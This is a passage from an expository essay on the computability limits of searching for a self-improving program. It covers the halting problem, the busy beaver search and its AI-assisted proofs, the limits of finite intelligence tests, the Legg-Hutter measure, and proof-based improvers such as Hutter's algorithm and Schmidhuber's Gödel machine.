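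The same applies to a seed program that follows instructions. If someone tells it to run Q and resume improving only when Q halts, it will never resume if Q runs forever. Even a searcher who understood the seed perfectly could not always tell from the instructions whether it would go on improving.

For halting, whether the difficult programs are rare enough to ignore depends on the programming language. In one model, nearly all random programs soon run off the end of the memory tape and crash, so a procedure that predicts this is nearly always right. On the universal machines that theorists usually consider, every procedure fails on a share of programs that does not shrink to zero as programs get longer, although that share may be tiny. Even a procedure with a low failure rate may be useless. If seed programs are very rare, a procedure that always answers "no" is right about nearly every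 string but never finds a seed program.

The strongest form of the objection is that the searcher needs only one seed. A procedure could still work without classifying most programs, as long as it confirmed at least one unbounded improver and never accepted a program that stalls. None of the constructions rules out such a procedure, and this is the idea behind accepting only programs with a proof of improvement.

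Making H superintelligent would not remove the limit, because the halting proof does not depend on how H works. Fox considers whether a superintelligent machine might exploit unusual physics to compute something that no Turing machine can. As far as current physics indicates, it could not, because a quantum computer can simulate any physical system and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. Exotic hardware might compute some answers faster, but it would not make the halting problem decidable.

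### The objection that every real computer is finite

The proofs assume a machine with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with m bits of memory, counting everything that can affect its next step, can be in at most 2^m states. If it receives no input, each state determines the next, so within 2^m steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. A searcher could run it for 2^m steps to find out which, so halting is decidable for such machines.

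If the score depends only on the machine's m bits of state, it can take at most 2^m values, so it has a maximum. A sealed machine of fixed size therefore cannot improve without limit. The objection does make the question decidable, but only because the answer is always no, which rules out the success the searcher was hoping for.

An unbounded improver would have to keep acquiring memory, so the bound of 2^m steps, which requires a fixed m, would not apply to it. For different reasons, Hutter similarly considers an intelligence explosion implausible in a simulated society with fixed computing resources, even if its members keep improving their algorithms.

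A program on a finite machine can still pass a fixed level. If the machine has m bits of memory, a searcher could in principle determine whether the score ever passes 100 by running it for 2^m steps, using a counter of about m extra bits to know when to stop. But for a machine with only 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory, 2^m is more than the 10^120 operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe, and a laptop has more than ten billion bits.

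A procedure can predict the results of many programs without running them for the full time limit, but a version of the halting proof shows that no procedure can do this for all programs. Suppose that for every time limit T, a predictor needed at most T/2 steps to determine whether a program's score would pass 100 within T steps. A program could then run the predictor on its own code and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what was predicted. If the prediction was that it would pass 100, it would do nothing, and otherwise it would output a stored piece of work that scores 101. For a large enough T, the predictor would be wrong about this program. With a time limit, the searcher can always get an answer by running the program until the limit, but no general method can get the answer for every program in less than about half that time.

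## An exhaustive search that was carried out: the busy beaver machines

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes an exhaustive search that an online group of mostly programmers and students completed in 2024. The group proved, for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols, whether it ever halts. The undecidability of halting does not rule this out, because that result applies to the set of all programs and this list was finite.

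The search settled one case of the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Each machine works on an endless tape of cells that all contain 0 at the start. At each step, the machine uses its current state and the symbol in the current cell to look up an entry in a table. The entry gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. If the entry is empty, the machine halts. The problem is to find S(n), the most steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, excluding machines that run forever.

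Radó wanted a simple example of a function that no program can compute. A program that could compute S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem for these machines, since any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt. People can still work out S(n) for particular values of n, and by 1983 they had proved the first four, which are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

### Shortening the list

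A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry is either empty or contains one of 4n instructions (two symbols, two directions and n states), so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines. For five states this is 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, about as many as there are strings of 44 bits. At one operation per machine, the imaginary supercomputer would get through them in less than 20 microseconds. (The earlier count of 15-state machines used a slightly different convention, in which a machine also writes a symbol and moves as it halts.)

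Most of these machines are duplicates. The group avoided them with a method that Allen Brady introduced in 1963, which fills in each table entry only when the machine reaches it. The search starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches an empty entry. It then makes one copy of the machine for each instruction that could go there, runs each copy until it reaches another empty entry, and so on.

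Suppose the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state. The machine then moves right forever and never uses the other nine entries. There are 21^9 ways of filling those entries, about 794 billion, and the search counts them all as one machine. It also skips mirror images and machines that differ only in the names of their states.

| States | Possible machines | Equivalent in bits | Machines left to examine | S(n) |
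|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 13 | 61 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 22 | 5,417 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 33 | 858,909 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 44 | 181,385,789 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10^16 | 56 | about 33 billion | unknown |

For five states, the method leaves about one in 92,000 machines to check, which reduces the search as much as making every program 16 bits shorter. The remaining list still becomes about 200 times longer with each additional state.

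The method necessarily involves the halting problem, because the searcher can ignore the empty entries in a machine's table only if they know that the machine will never reach them. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nobody could have known the exact figure of 181,385,789 until the whole proof was finished.

### Finding the record and proving it

In 1983, a competition in Dortmund to find long-running five-state machines produced one that halts after 134,467 steps. Six years later, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock ran a version of Brady's enumeration for about ten days, stopping each machine at a fixed number of steps. They found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps.

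No one found a five-state machine that runs longer than the record machine before halting, but it took 35 years to prove that none exists. In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it. A modern computer can easily run the record machine until it halts. The proof was hard because other machines were still running, and any of them might have halted later and broken the record.

### What the deciders do

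The group wrote programs called deciders, which examine a machine and output "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". The third option is what makes them possible. A decider can be right whenever it commits itself, as long as it is allowed to give up on some machines. The group applied one decider after another, and each had to deal only with the machines that the earlier ones had left unsettled:

| Method | Machines settled |
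|---|---|
| Short runs and loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets based on short stretches of tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets based on repeated words | 6,577 |
| Closed sets based on more general automata | 40 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |

The first method settled almost 97% of the machines. About 48 million halted during a short run, and another 127 million entered a loop. In some loops the machine returns to an earlier state and position with the same tape, and in others it repeats the same behaviour further and further along the tape.

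Some machines never halt but also never repeat. Suppose a machine moves back and forth across an unbroken row of 1s, adding a 1 at each end, and would halt only if it found a 0 inside the row. Its tape keeps growing, so a loop detector finds nothing. We can still prove that it runs forever by considering the set of all situations in which the tape contains a single unbroken row. The machine starts in this set, because a blank tape counts as a row of length zero. Every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set, and the machine doesn't halt in any of them.

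The remaining deciders look for such a closed set and differ mainly in the kinds of set they can describe. The set may include many situations that never occur, which often makes it simpler than an exact description of the run. Finding a suitable set can take a lot of work, but checking it is quick. For the 40 machines in the fourth row of the table, the final proof contains sets found beforehand and only checks them.

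### The last five-state machines

The first three methods left 260 of the 181 million machines, and 13 of those needed individual proofs. Many of the hardest were already well known from a program that Georgi Georgiev, a programmer who uses the name Skelet, published in 2003. It left 43 five-state machines unsettled, and they are still named after him.

Skelet #1 eventually enters a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps of apparently chaotic behaviour. The imaginary supercomputer would need more than 10^26 years to run that many steps, so nobody could have recognised the loop by running the machine one step at a time. Judged by how long it kept doing something new, the machine would have looked like a success for far longer than the age of the universe.

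Skelet #17 was the last machine to be settled. Every earlier attempt to classify it had failed before Xu (2024) proved, in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, that it never halts. Its tape encodes a disguised form of Gray code, a way of counting in which each number differs from the one before in a single digit. The machine's whole table has ten entries, but the computer-checked version of the proof takes up almost 7,000 lines.

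### Checking 181 million answers

Proofs of this kind are hard to trust, because a single overlooked machine could make the answer wrong. For his published proof that S(4) is 107, Brady examined the last machines by reading long printouts of their runs, and reported that he had determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. Georgiev's program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

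In 2024, a contributor known only as mxdys put the whole five-state argument into Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Running the enumeration inside such a program had seemed impractical, and most of the group had not expected anyone to do it. The finished proof builds all 181,385,789 machines and runs the deciders on them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file, which contains the main statement and the definitions it depends on.

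A second proof checker, Lean, has since confirmed the result. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on busy beaver research, Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for the parts about Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Those parts were added by 25 July.

### Six states

The best six-state machine so far also comes from mxdys, who found it in June 2025. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives its running time as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10), or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the full expression, the first tower has eight tens, the second has as many tens as the value of the first, and the third has as many tens as the value of the second. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that such numbers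 are physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

No computer will ever run this six-state machine to the end, because the run is vastly longer than Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations for the whole universe. People know that it halts only because they have proved rules that summarise enormous numbers of steps at once. Halting is semi-decidable, so running a halting machine for long enough would in principle confirm that it halts, but with six states this method is already impractical.

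Researchers have nevertheless settled nearly all of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,458,704 undecided machines in May 2023, 1,326 at the end of 2025 and 608 on 30 October 2026. The last two figures count each group of equivalent machines once. Counting every machine separately gives 1,303 for October.

BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for September attributes a clear rise in solved machines largely to AI systems. Stérin (2026) had already reported in February, in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in the four-state proof without human help beyond the prompt.

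Sometimes an analysis only gives a better description of the problem. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Google DeepMind that runs a machine, looks for patterns on its tape and conjectures rules that cover many steps at a time. It then tries to prove the rules and has Lean check the proof. For each of eleven six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis, the system proved that the machine halts if and only if a corresponding arithmetical process reaches a certain condition. It did not determine whether any of the eleven processes ever reaches its condition.

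### Antihydra

Busy beaver researchers call a machine a Cryptid if its halting depends on a mathematical problem that appears hard. The best-known six-state example is Antihydra, which the group identified in June 2024. Its table has 12 entries, and a few lines of arithmetic describe everything important about its run.

Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter, and if it is odd, subtract 1. Then multiply the number by 3/2, rounding down, and repeat. Antihydra halts if and only if the counter ever reaches −1. The process begins as follows:

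| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The counter can reach −1 only if the sequence has at some point contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers came up at random, like fair coin tosses, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average, and its chance of ever falling from n to −1 would be about 0.618^(n+1). BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2^38 steps, about 275 billion, after which the counter stood above 137 billion. On the coin-toss assumption, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is less than 1 in 10^(28 billion).

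This is overwhelming evidence of a sort, but it is not a proof, because the numbers follow a fixed rule and are not random. An unknown regularity could in principle produce a long run of odd ones. Apart from rounding, each number is a constant multiplied by a power of 3/2, so whether Antihydra halts depends on which of these rounded values are odd. Mahler's problem, a long-standing question in number theory, concerns the fractional parts of similar multiples, and mathematicians know little about how those are distributed.

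A proof that half of the numbers are odd in the long run would show that the counter eventually climbs for good, but the counter could still dip to −1 before then, at a step too late for any simulation to reach. To rule that out, the proof would also need to establish how soon the proportions settle down.

The wiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved in late October 2026. Other Cryptids have more even odds. The researchers estimate that one six-state machine has a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of running forever, so even a searcher willing to accept probable answers would learn little. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly in jest, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Brady's similar prediction about S(5) was proved wrong after 34 years.

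### What carries over to the search for a seed

In the busy beaver search, recognising success became difficult long before enumerating the machines did. If the imaginary supercomputer had been running since the Big Bang and used one operation per machine, it could have gone through every machine with up to ten states. With far more modest computers, people have enumerated the six-state machines but have not yet determined what a few hundred of them will do. A seed program of the same length as a six-state machine would have only about 56 bits, extremely short by any of the earlier estimates.

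The difficulty may ease as AI systems get better at proofs, and the fall from 1,326 undecided machines to 608 in ten months suggests that it will. But any fixed set of axioms has limits. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel shows that those axioms cannot prove that it does. In September 2026, a Twitter user who had used GPT-6 Astra to find a smaller machine of this kind reported reducing it to 256 states. Its table could be written in about 5,100 bits, which is less than a page of text.

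In other ways, the busy beaver researchers had an easier task than the searcher. Everyone agrees what it means for a machine to halt, and no one has to choose a score. The machines also receive no input, so each has only one possible run, unlike a seed program that reads books or takes instructions.

The deciders also test whether a machine halts, not whether it improves. A machine that improved without limit would be classed with the 133 million five-state machines that the group proved to run forever and then set aside, as would every empty loop. Some of the methods would still help. A machine that returns to exactly the same situation cannot keep improving on any score that depends only on that situation. But a machine that repeats its behaviour further along the tape may keep writing more 1s, and would count as an unbounded success if the score were the number of 1s.

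Proving the record for five states required determining whether each machine on the list halts. The searcher needs only one seed and could ignore all the undecided programs after finding it. But recognising the seed still requires a conclusion about that program's whole future, which can be hard to reach even for a simple program. Antihydra's rules fit in a few sentences, and no one yet knows whether it halts.

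## What a finite test can show

The busy beaver researchers wanted a proof about every machine, but an experimenter might settle for watching each candidate for a limited time. Suppose program A gains one point each time its running time doubles, forever. Program B does the same until step 2^50, then stops improving for good. Program C scores nothing until step 2^50, then gains ten points with every doubling.

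| Steps | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2^30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2^50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2^60 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 2^70 | 70 | 50 | 200 |

A laptop that runs a billion steps a second needs about two weeks to reach step 2^50. At that point A and B have identical records, so any rule based on the record alone must accept both or reject both. A longer test would expose B, but for every time limit there is another program that copies A until just after the limit and then stops improving. Such copies are hardly longer than A. The instruction to stop improving at step 2^m takes a fixed number of bits plus those needed to write m, and ten bits are enough for any m up to 1,023. So for each program that improves without limit, the list contains about a thousand slightly longer programs that eventually stall.

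After two weeks, C has the same record as an empty loop. An experimenter who discards it loses the best of the three programs.

Late starters can also arise naturally. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare two agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 in every cycle. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 each time. The other explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 each time. After 100 cycles the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90, but the explorer draws level at cycle 640 and leads from then on. A tester who looked at the latest rewards instead of the total would already prefer the explorer at cycle 100, but not at cycle 80.

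With any time limit, the searcher may therefore accept a program that is about to stall or reject one that has not yet started to improve. More time helps only with the wrong rejections. A dovetailing search never has to discard a program, because it can always give it more time, but it ends only when the searcher accepts a program, and that program may be about to stall.

### A safe time limit that nobody can compute

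If the question is only whether programs halt or reach a fixed target, each program length has a safe time limit, which is the longest time that any successful program of that length takes.

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay illustrate this with the eight 3-bit programs of a simple machine. Two halt at step 1, one halts at each of steps 8, 14, 15 and 16, and two never halt. An experimenter who gave up at step 5 would discard six programs, four of which would have halted. Giving up after step 16 would be safe, but the experimenter could not know this from watching the programs run. According to *Asymptotic behaviour of Turing Machines*, the safe limit for programs of n bits is essentially a busy beaver value, so no program can compute it for every n.

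Calude and Stay therefore look for a limit that is only probably safe. They assume a computable probability distribution for running times and calculate a time after which the chance that a program will still halt is as small as one likes. The limit depends on this assumption, and a distribution that fits most programs may be badly wrong about a seed that has to learn for years.

They also prove, without that assumption, that n-bit programs can halt at only a tiny fraction of all late times. The time at which a program halts has a short description, namely the program and an instruction to count its steps, and few large numbers have such short descriptions. The proof applies only after at least 2^(2n+1) steps, which for 60-bit programs is 2^121, more than the imaginary supercomputer could have performed since the Big Bang. And although the possible halting times are sparse, many of the programs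 still running might halt at one of them.

### Targets that a search can confirm

The searcher can avoid much of this difficulty by looking for a particular result instead of endless improvement. Suppose the searcher writes 100 unsolved mathematical problems in a formal language and stops at the first program that prints solutions to all of them, with proofs that a proof checker accepts. The searcher will then recognise success, and B would be as useful as A if it solved all the problems before stalling.

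Hoyrup (2015) explains in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* that a procedure that accepts a program based on its outputs has read only finitely many of them, so it must also accept every other program that starts with the same outputs. Checking outputs can therefore confirm that a program has solved 100 listed problems, but not that it will solve infinitely many.

Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that classifies every program correctly, and a search for a fixed target requires recognising just one success. Yampolskiy's objection that the theorem is an obstacle to program search is therefore too strong. Since a program can be far more capable than any person without improving forever, undecidability does not prevent a search from finding a superhuman program. The amount of computation the search requires is a much more serious obstacle.

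The searcher still has to choose the target carefully, because a single problem, such as factoring one number, favours a narrow method. Suppose each of the 100 problems has a specialised solver of 50 bits, while one general program of 1,000 bits can solve them all. The specialised solver is much easier to find if the test is one problem, but solving all 100 that way takes 5,000 bits, so the general program is shorter. A long and varied list of problems therefore favours general ability, but searching all programs of 1,000 bits is far beyond what the whole universe could do.

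### The Legg-Hutter measure

A list of 100 problems tests only what its author thought of including. Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence over every environment that a computer could simulate. As Legg and Veness (2011) recount in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula is

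Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. As in AIXI, each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments: a guessing game of 3 bits, a pattern game of 5 bits, and chess, set at 10 bits for simplicity. A program that earns the full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 2^-10, or about 0.001. A simple learner that earns half the reward in the two easy games and nothing at chess scores ½ × (1/8 + 1/32), or about 0.078, 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

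The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

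Legg and Hutter use their weights to answer the common objection that the "No Free Lunch" theorems make general intelligence impossible. According to those theorems, all methods perform equally well when averaged equally over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that their average is not an equal one, but their ranking of agents then depends on the preference for simple environments.

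No program can compute the measure. Proving that an environment has a complexity of exactly 100 bits would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may still be running. Legg and Hutter accept that a practical test can only use a sample of environments. They compare this to testing whether a sequence is random. Statisticians can check for many kinds of pattern, but a sequence that passes may contain one they didn't check for. If randomness were defined as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, someone could write a program that passed a fixed intelligence test without being intelligent.

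One remedy is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's computable measure. The C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo helped develop, uses this measure to rate puzzles like those in ordinary intelligence tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with "m", has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences have higher values. Legg and Hutter object that fixed puzzles do not test how well an agent acts in a world that responds to it.

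Legg and Veness built a finite test. It generates random programs in a tiny programming language, uses each as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. An environment has 1,000 steps to respond in each cycle, and the test discards any that takes longer. About 90% stay within the limit. Legg and Veness see little practical difference between an environment that never responds and one that responds too slowly. But the test therefore contains no environment that needs a long calculation to respond, so a time limit can distort the choice of environments as well as the judgement of the candidates.

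### Trade-offs and superhuman candidates

A self-improving program also has to compare its old version with its new one. Yampolskiy argues that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always comes with a loss in another. Suppose the old version scores 80 at chess and 40 at poker, while the new one scores 70 and 60. If both games count equally, the new version has the higher average, 65 to 60. If chess counts three times as much as poker, the old version has the higher average, 70 to 67.5.

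Yampolskiy is right that someone has to choose the weights, but wrong that every change involves a loss. A new version that gives the same answers in less time, with no more memory, is better without being worse at anything. Luck can also distort the comparison. When Legg and Veness compare two versions of an agent, they use the same sample of environments for both, so that neither wins by getting easier tasks.

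Yampolskiy considers it an unsolved problem how a system could test intelligence greater than its own. A tester can still assess some abilities that exceed its own. It can check the prime factors of a number without being able to find them, and a weak chess player can let two strong programs play each other and see which wins. But no such shortcut exists for a plan whose consequences will take 50 years to appear, or for an argument the tester cannot follow. A test limited to easily checked tasks would give little evidence of a candidate's ability in long-term planning or difficult reasoning.

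### Whether general intelligence can be certified

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that no procedure can reliably certify artificial general intelligence (AGI). In Majumdar's definition, an agent is general only relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a method of scoring, and a finite budget of time, memory and other resources. The agent must also meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means scoring above a threshold on all but a small share of the tasks. Others require the agent to adapt to new tasks, benefit from earlier ones, and judge its own chances of success accurately.

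Majumdar's main theorem is that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every agent, whether that agent is general in this sense, so no agent can contain one. Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it depends on an agent certifying its own generality or its successor's.

The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which does not fit the definition. The theorem concerns programs that may never answer, but Majumdar's agents must stay within a finite budget, so an examiner can run each one to that limit and look at its answer.

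Hoyrup shows that when every program in a class is certain to finish, procedures can decide some properties that only some of the programs have. In such a class, a procedure can use a program's outputs and an upper limit on the program's length to confirm anything it could confirm from the code.

Suppose the tasks have known, computable probabilities and neither they nor the agent involve chance. A tester could run the agent on one task after another, within its budget, until the remaining tasks had a total probability of less than one in a million. This might take an extremely long time, but it would always finish. It would give the agent's success rate to within one in a million, so only agents that close to the pass mark would remain in doubt.

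Another of Majumdar's theorems, closer to ordinary testing, holds that no finite record of an agent's performance can settle whether the agent is general for every possible distribution of tasks. This is true of borderline cases. If the agent may fail at most 5% of its tasks, no fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 5.0001%. But a tester who only needs to distinguish 2% from 8% could set 500 random tasks and accept the agent if it fails fewer than 25. At either rate, this test would give the wrong result less than 1% of the time.

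Those 500 tasks have to resemble the ones the agent will face later, so Majumdar is right to emphasise the distribution. A program that keeps improving will presumably move on to tasks unlike any in the original test. Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. If that rate is 5%, the proof applies only to shifts of more than 5%.

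### False positives in a large search

Even a very reliable test makes many mistakes if the searcher uses it on enough programs. Suppose there are 2^60 candidates and a useless program passes with probability 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. This is the chance of guessing the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. The expected number of useless programs that pass is

2^60 × 2^-40 = 2^20,

or about a million. If the list also contains one real seed program, and it passes, the searcher still has to find it among a million useless ones.

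If the useless programs are only guessing, a longer test solves the problem with little extra computation. A test with 80 questions would reduce the expected number of useless programs that pass to 2^-20, or about one millionth. Only the programs that passed the first 40 questions would need to be asked the other 40.

Adding questions does not screen out programs that pass for some other reason. If one program in 2^30 exploits a flaw in the scoring, about a billion of the candidates will pass no matter how many questions the searcher adds.

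Choosing the candidate with the highest score has a similar weakness, because the winner will probably have been lucky. A bound that Majumdar uses for learning also applies here. If the choice depends on n independent test tasks and scores range from 0 to 1, the expected gap between the winner's test score and its true average is at most √(2I/n), where I is the information the choice contains about the tasks. A choice among 2^60 candidates contains at most 60 bits, or about 42 of the natural units the formula uses. To guarantee an expected gap of no more than 0.1, the searcher would need about 8,300 tasks.

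A search for a checkable result, such as a proof, does not have this problem, because a correct proof is correct even if a program printed it by luck. Luck matters when the searcher treats the result as evidence of what the program will do next. No number of extra tasks can rule out that the winner, like program B, will stall soon after the test. As Fox points out, certainty that a machine will behave as desired requires a mathematical proof based on a description of the machine.

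## Accepting only programs with a proof of improvement

A proof can establish something about a program's entire future, which no finite test can do. Nobody could have confirmed that Skelet #17 never halts by watching it run, but a finite proof shows it. A searcher could therefore list proofs along with programs, and accept a program only if it comes with a proof that it will keep improving.

A computer can check a formal proof mechanically, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The searcher can therefore go through all strings, much as AIXItl does in its setup phase, and stop at the first that proves a statement of the form "program p improves without limit". If the axioms are true, p does improve without limit.

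### Good programs without a proof

A search through all proofs will eventually confirm every provable improver, so provable improvement is semi-decidable. Unbounded self-improvement is not, so if any program improves without limit, some programs do so without a proof that they do. There must be infinitely many of these, because otherwise a searcher could store them in a finite list and confirm every case. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument to show that any system that changes its code only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement misses infinitely many real improvements.

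For example, suppose a program runs an improver while looking for a contradiction in the searcher's axioms, and shuts down if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program improves forever. As with the 748-state machine, the axioms cannot prove that it does, because this would prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed such axioms cannot do.

The searcher loses nothing by missing this program, because the improver on its own is also in the list and may well have a proof. The proof requirement does real harm only if all the good programs lack proofs, or if their proofs are too long to find. The second possibility is hard to exclude, because no algorithm can calculate, for every provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Such an algorithm would let us solve the halting problem by checking all proofs up to that limit.

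### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter applied proof search to ordinary computing problems in 2002. Here an improvement is a program that does the same job faster. The user supplies a slow but correct program, such as the standard method for multiplying two tables of numbers, and an input x. Three processes then run in parallel:

- Process A gets 10% of the time. It lists all proofs and looks for those showing that some program p always gives the same output as the original, and that its running time never exceeds some limit t. It adds each such pair to a list.
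- Process B also gets 10%. It calculates the time limits for the input x, and whenever it finds a lower one than before, the corresponding program becomes the favourite.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the favourite for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, each time starting again with whichever program is then the favourite. When one finishes, C prints its answer.

Let t(x) be the proven time limit of a fast program p on the input x, and s(x) the time it takes to calculate that limit. Hutter proves that the total time is at most

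5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The bound holds for every program with a suitable proof, so the algorithm is at most about five times slower than the fastest of them on large enough problems, provided that the time limit is quick to calculate.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its last run takes at most twice the time limit t(x), and all its runs together take at most twice as long as the last, so C runs for at most 4 × t(x) steps. Since C gets only 80% of the time, those steps take at most 5 × t(x).

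Levin search multiplies the running time by about 2^l on every input. In Hutter's algorithm, most of the search instead adds a fixed number of steps, the constant c. If the proof has L bits, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², ignoring a further factor that Hutter leaves unspecified. For a proof of 100 bits, this is about 10^36 steps, or 32 billion years on the imaginary supercomputer. Within Lloyd's limit, the whole universe could perform enough steps for a proof of about 375 bits.

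The standard method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. If a much faster method had a 100-bit proof, the tables would need about 800 billion rows before the standard method took as long as finding that proof. Process A does not depend on the input, so a user with many problems of the same kind would have to spend these c steps only once. Hutter admits that the constants are tremendous and suggests that better theorem provers could reduce them.

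Some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of ever faster ones. Hutter's theorem is compatible with this because it covers only programs with proofs. The theorem is also useful for searching programs in order of length, because adding the three processes to the shortest program that provably does a job lengthens it by only a fixed amount, and the result is as fast as the theorem guarantees. Speed therefore doesn't require very long programs, apart from the constants.

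Process A could never prove that Hutter's whole algorithm is correct. The algorithm gives right answers only if the logical system never proves two programs equivalent when they are not, and a proof of that within the system would also prove the system consistent. People can prove the algorithm correct by reasoning from outside the system, but a machine that accepts only proofs within the system cannot.

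### The Gödel machine

Hutter's three processes never change, so the algorithm cannot improve its own way of finding proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning method, and divides its time between running this solver and looking for proofs. Its axioms describe:

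- how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the rewards the machine can receive and the costs of its actions, including computation
- what its designers know or assume about the environment
- the usual rules of arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including the machine's own code
- the utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

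Including the machine's own code is not circular, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The proof searcher uses Levin search to run short programs that write proofs, instead of listing proofs directly. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. A proof technique can add only axioms, valid inferences and facts read from the machine's memory, so no false step can enter a proof if the axioms are true. Reading from memory lets the machine use what it has observed or computed, which helps because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it prints.

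A proof technique can also write a new program to take over from the current one. The machine switches to it only after proving the inequality

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁),

where u is the utility from that moment on. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because preparing the switch takes time. If the proof arrives too late, the machine ignores it. Otherwise it waits until t₁ and hands over control. The new program may then replace everything except parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may even change the utility function, but only if the change is better according to the old one.

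Schmidhuber proves that any switch made in this way is globally optimal, because the right-hand side of the inequality includes whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. Program X would earn two points an hour but would stop looking for improvements. If the machine kept searching, it would find program Y after 100 hours, and Y earns three points an hour. Waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points, while switching to X is worth only 2,000. The inequality is false, so the machine cannot prove it from true axioms, and it waits. If Y would take 600 hours to find, waiting would be worth only 1,800 points, and switching to X would be better.

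"Globally optimal" here means optimal relative to the axioms, the utility function and the original proof searcher. It does not guarantee that the machine will ever switch solvers, and a machine that never finds a proof will keep its first solver forever without contradicting the theorem.

The inequality also looks extremely hard to prove, since it concerns everything a long search might find. Schmidhuber replies that the proof only has to show which side is greater. If a quick change would make part of the proof searcher twice as fast, the machine can prove the change is worthwhile without calculating either value. He expects limited changes like this to be easier to justify than complete rewrites.

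Proofs have an advantage over the tests in Levin search. Testing how much reward a way of behaving earns over a lifetime takes a lifetime, so a machine could test only one, whereas checking a proof about that behaviour may take a fraction of a second.

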